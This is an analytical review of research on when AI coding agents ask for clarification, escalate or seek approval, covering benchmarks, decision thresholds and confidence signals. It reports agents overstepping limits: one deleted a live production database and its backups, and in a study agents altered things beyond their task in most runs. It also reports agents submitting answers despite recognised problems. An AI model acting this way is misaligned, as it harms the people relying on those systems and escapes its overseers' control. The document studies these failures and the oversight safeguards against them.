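An agent that guesses can do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident that year at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, but its instruction did not confine it to that environment. It deleted the company's live database and the backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

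### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice such gaps. They took 300 well-specified tasks, half in software engineering and half in answering questions from a database with the query language SQL. Annotators then put three to five gaps, called blockers, into each task:

- Missing information (42% of blockers). For example, a question asks for the number of quick pit stops without defining "quick".
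- Ambiguous requests (36%). A question concerns countries in the Middle East, but people differ on which countries belong there.
- Contradictions (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

An agent cannot look up or easily guess the missing information, and many of these gaps, or blockers, appear only once it starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could inspect the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the tasks.

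The agent sends its questions to a simulated person. A second language model compares each question with the list of blockers. It returns the missing information if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it asks about:

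Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of the blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 score is 14.5%, compared with 44% under an ordinary average. An agent that asks one good question and then guesses the rest has perfect precision but 20% recall, and scores 33%. Ask-F1 therefore penalises both constant asking and silent guessing.

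In the table, a model solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
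| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The drop in solved tasks is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. If it catches each of four blockers 60% of the time, independently, it catches all four in 13% of attempts. Given three attempts, it catches all four at least once on 34% of tasks, which is close to the database results for Gemini and Claude. Recall is therefore a fairer measure of how often these models noticed a gap.

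The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and usually carried on with a wrong belief, so having someone to ask changed little. Claude was more likely to recognise that it was stuck. In a sample of 20 database failures where it had nobody to ask and had pursued the wrong goal or invented something, its reasoning acknowledged the problem in nine, but it still submitted an answer. The share was almost the same (eight of 20) when it could ask someone. A detector could have found the uncertainty in Claude's text, but nothing linked it to a request for help.

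### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues suspect that models ask badly because their training rewards completed tasks and answers that people like, and neither reward penalises confidently solving the wrong problem. They therefore trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward for good questions. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received the share of blockers it had found. An agent that finds three of four blockers with three good questions, and also asks two bad ones, gets 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45.

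With these numbers, a question is worthwhile on average if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a blocker, even without the final bonus. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty.

After the model was trained on 120 tasks of one type, its precision and recall improved on 30 new tasks of that type, and it solved more of them. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. That is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of typical database gaps. But both types of task used the same simulated person and the same three kinds of blocker. Every task also had at least three blockers, so the experiment does not show how often the trained model would ask questions when nothing was missing.

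Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give a question a higher reward if the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer. A separate reward teaches the agent to ask only when the request is ambiguous. With prompts alone, models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information.

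*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, which needs no training reward. It has a coding agent draft several questions, then discards any that the instructions already answer or that don't affect what the program must do. Averaged over four coding agents, the method beat the best alternative by about 14 percentage points on a similar combined score.

### Newer models

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77%, Grok 4.7 76% and GPT 6 Astra 65%. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The best are close to what the April models scored with full information. Some of the rise may come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38%, up from 24% in the paper.

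HiL-Bench also makes asking easier than it often is in practice, because its instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. When these users want information, they often leave out requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

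Many of the questions were also poor. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Answers could also cause the agent to fail. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. All four runs failed, while a run without questions succeeded.

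The timing of questions also matters. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compares coding agents that ask all their questions before writing any code with agents that can keep asking as they work. With one of the two models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven only when the agent could keep asking. With the other, the counts were 29 and three. The agents in *SWE-Clar* also read the client's materials before asking, so these results are compatible with those of HiL-Bench, where gaps emerge during the work. Both are consistent with an agent that explores first, then asks, and then commits to a solution.

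### How often agents stop in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than its users interrupted it.

Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Without a record of what the users wanted, nobody can calculate precision or recall for these sessions.

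### What an error costs and what a person's time costs

An agent that notices its uncertainty still has to decide whether it is large enough to justify a question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the person is always right, which reduces the deferral rule to Chow's. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of the person's time / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 75%.

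DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the model also received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score got their loan. By varying this accuracy, the researchers could find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they treat as its threshold.

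The thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a person's time, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost eleven times as much. The estimates for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, so these models tended to escalate even when the hint was almost certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold, so a company that switched models could unintentionally change its staff's workload.

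The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. Without the hint, they overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its errors in individual situations ranged from underestimating by 38 percentage points to overestimating by 27.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two models to the 75% threshold. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

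| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 65% |
| Prompt states that an error costs four times as much | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning before the decision | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

Telling Qwen the costs helped little unless it also had room to reason about them. Fine-tuning worked best. After training on worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But the examples taught it to read its accuracy from the hint. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy and was right about 84% of the time. The training taught Qwen to do the arithmetic, but the agent still needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy.

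### Confidence over many steps

That estimate is harder to get in a long task. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong estimate for the whole task, even if every step's confidence is accurate. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, so the product is 25%. The task would succeed 50% of the time if both steps needed the same coin toss to land heads, and never if one needed heads and the other tails.

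They tested several signals on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. At each step, the agent stated how likely it was to complete the task. The table shows how well each signal ranked successful runs above failed ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of completing the task | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Product of the confidence in each step | 0.73 | 0.66 |
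| Number of steps taken so far | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A simple step counter did best, because successful runs tend to end early and failing ones tend to continue towards the limit. Llama's stated confidence was misleading, since it tended to be higher in runs that failed. In the last ten steps, Qwen overestimated its chance of success by 42 percentage points and Llama by 83.

Results differed on another task, in which agents answered questions that require several searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step counter did, although it was still too high throughout. Qwen was underconfident in early steps and overconfident in late ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers have to test a signal on each task where they plan to use it, and should check early and late steps separately.

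A step counter is also a poor alarm, because it warns only after much of the run is over. In the household runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. They got back to where they had been in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but completed the task in at most one in ten because they had used up too many steps. A useful flag would have to fire at the first error, when the agents were confident.

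Long conversations may also make agents less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which ten language models asked too few questions, and the shortfall grew as the dialogue went on.

### A threshold that changes during the task

Even with a good signal, one fixed threshold may not suit a whole task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small model that can hand its work to a larger one at any step. The small model keeps an estimate B of its chance of success. The expected cost of handing over is γ + (1 − q)L, where γ is the price of the handover, q is the larger model's chance of being right and L is the loss from a wrong answer. Finishing alone costs κ for each remaining step, plus (1 − B)L. The small model should therefore hand over when B is below

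q − γ/L + (steps left) × κ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, κ is 0.002, L is 1 and each task has 40 steps. The threshold starts at about 0.83 and falls to 0.75. The small model succeeds 60% of the time, so B starts below the threshold, and this rule hands over 62% of tasks after one step.

The rule hands over tasks too soon because it leaves out the value of waiting. Letting the small model take another step uses few resources and gives more evidence about whether it is on track. When Shaikh includes this value, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step because no more evidence can be gathered. This version handed over 40% of tasks instead of 68% and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%.

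Waiting is harmless here because the small model is only writing a draft. An agent that sends messages or deletes files may do damage while it gathers evidence, so it would need to meet a higher threshold before each such action.

Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks. A Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand tasks over to one with 7 billion. The smaller model estimated its chance of success from running averages of how certain it was of each word or symbol it wrote. Alone, the smaller model solved 62% of the tasks and the larger one 81%. With handovers, the pair solved 75% and together wrote about as much text as the smaller model did alone, because the smaller model abandoned bad attempts early. When it completed each draft before deciding whether to hand over, the pair achieved the same accuracy but wrote 41% more text than the smaller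 model alone.

This test used a constant threshold, so the evidence that a changing one helps comes only from the simulation. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, so many handovers could not have helped.

### When the agent is confident about the wrong aim

All these methods depend on the agent showing some sign of uncertainty. In another of Shaikh's simulations, 30% of the failing attempts gave the same signals as successful ones. This lowered accuracy from 95% to 86% and the share of tasks handed over from 47% to 37%, so the system asked for help less often even though it needed more. No threshold can separate these failures from the successes. The CoinRun agent that ran confidently past the coin had the same fault.

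Ji and colleagues found that coding agents often act on vague instructions. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would spread to a shared system. The agents ran without approval prompts. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed something it should have left alone or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. Vague targets caused most of the mistakes about what to change. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that the action could do wide and permanent damage.

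The best reply to this objection is a rule that ignores the agent's confidence. Lin and colleagues describe systems that allow or block whole classes of irreversible operations according to their risk. Under such a rule, an agent could not delete a live database without a person's approval, however sure it was.

The harness should enforce the rule, because instructing the model to follow it is less reliable. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents stopped to ask in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review an action first, compared with 16% where the user had told them to go ahead. They still failed to ask in about one in five cases where the user wanted a review.

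Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also takes up little of a person's time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that needed approval only for those would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. If it had to ask about every action, people might stop reading the requests. Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Ji and colleagues. Most of those actions were probably fine, but a person who approves nearly everything may also approve the deletion of the wrong database. The 0.8% estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and saw each one in isolation.

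The harness also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. The same command may be harmless on a test system but have permanent effects on a shared one, so the harness has to check what a command will affect and not just whether it is on a forbidden list. The request for approval should name the target so that the person can spot a mistake.

Such a rule does not prevent an agent from pursuing the wrong aim through reversible steps. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a project's README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, and the user had to interrupt and repeat the request. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to rely on this kind of correction. They let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9%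 of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting can redirect an agent that is editing the wrong file, but it can't undo an irreversible step such as deleting the backups.
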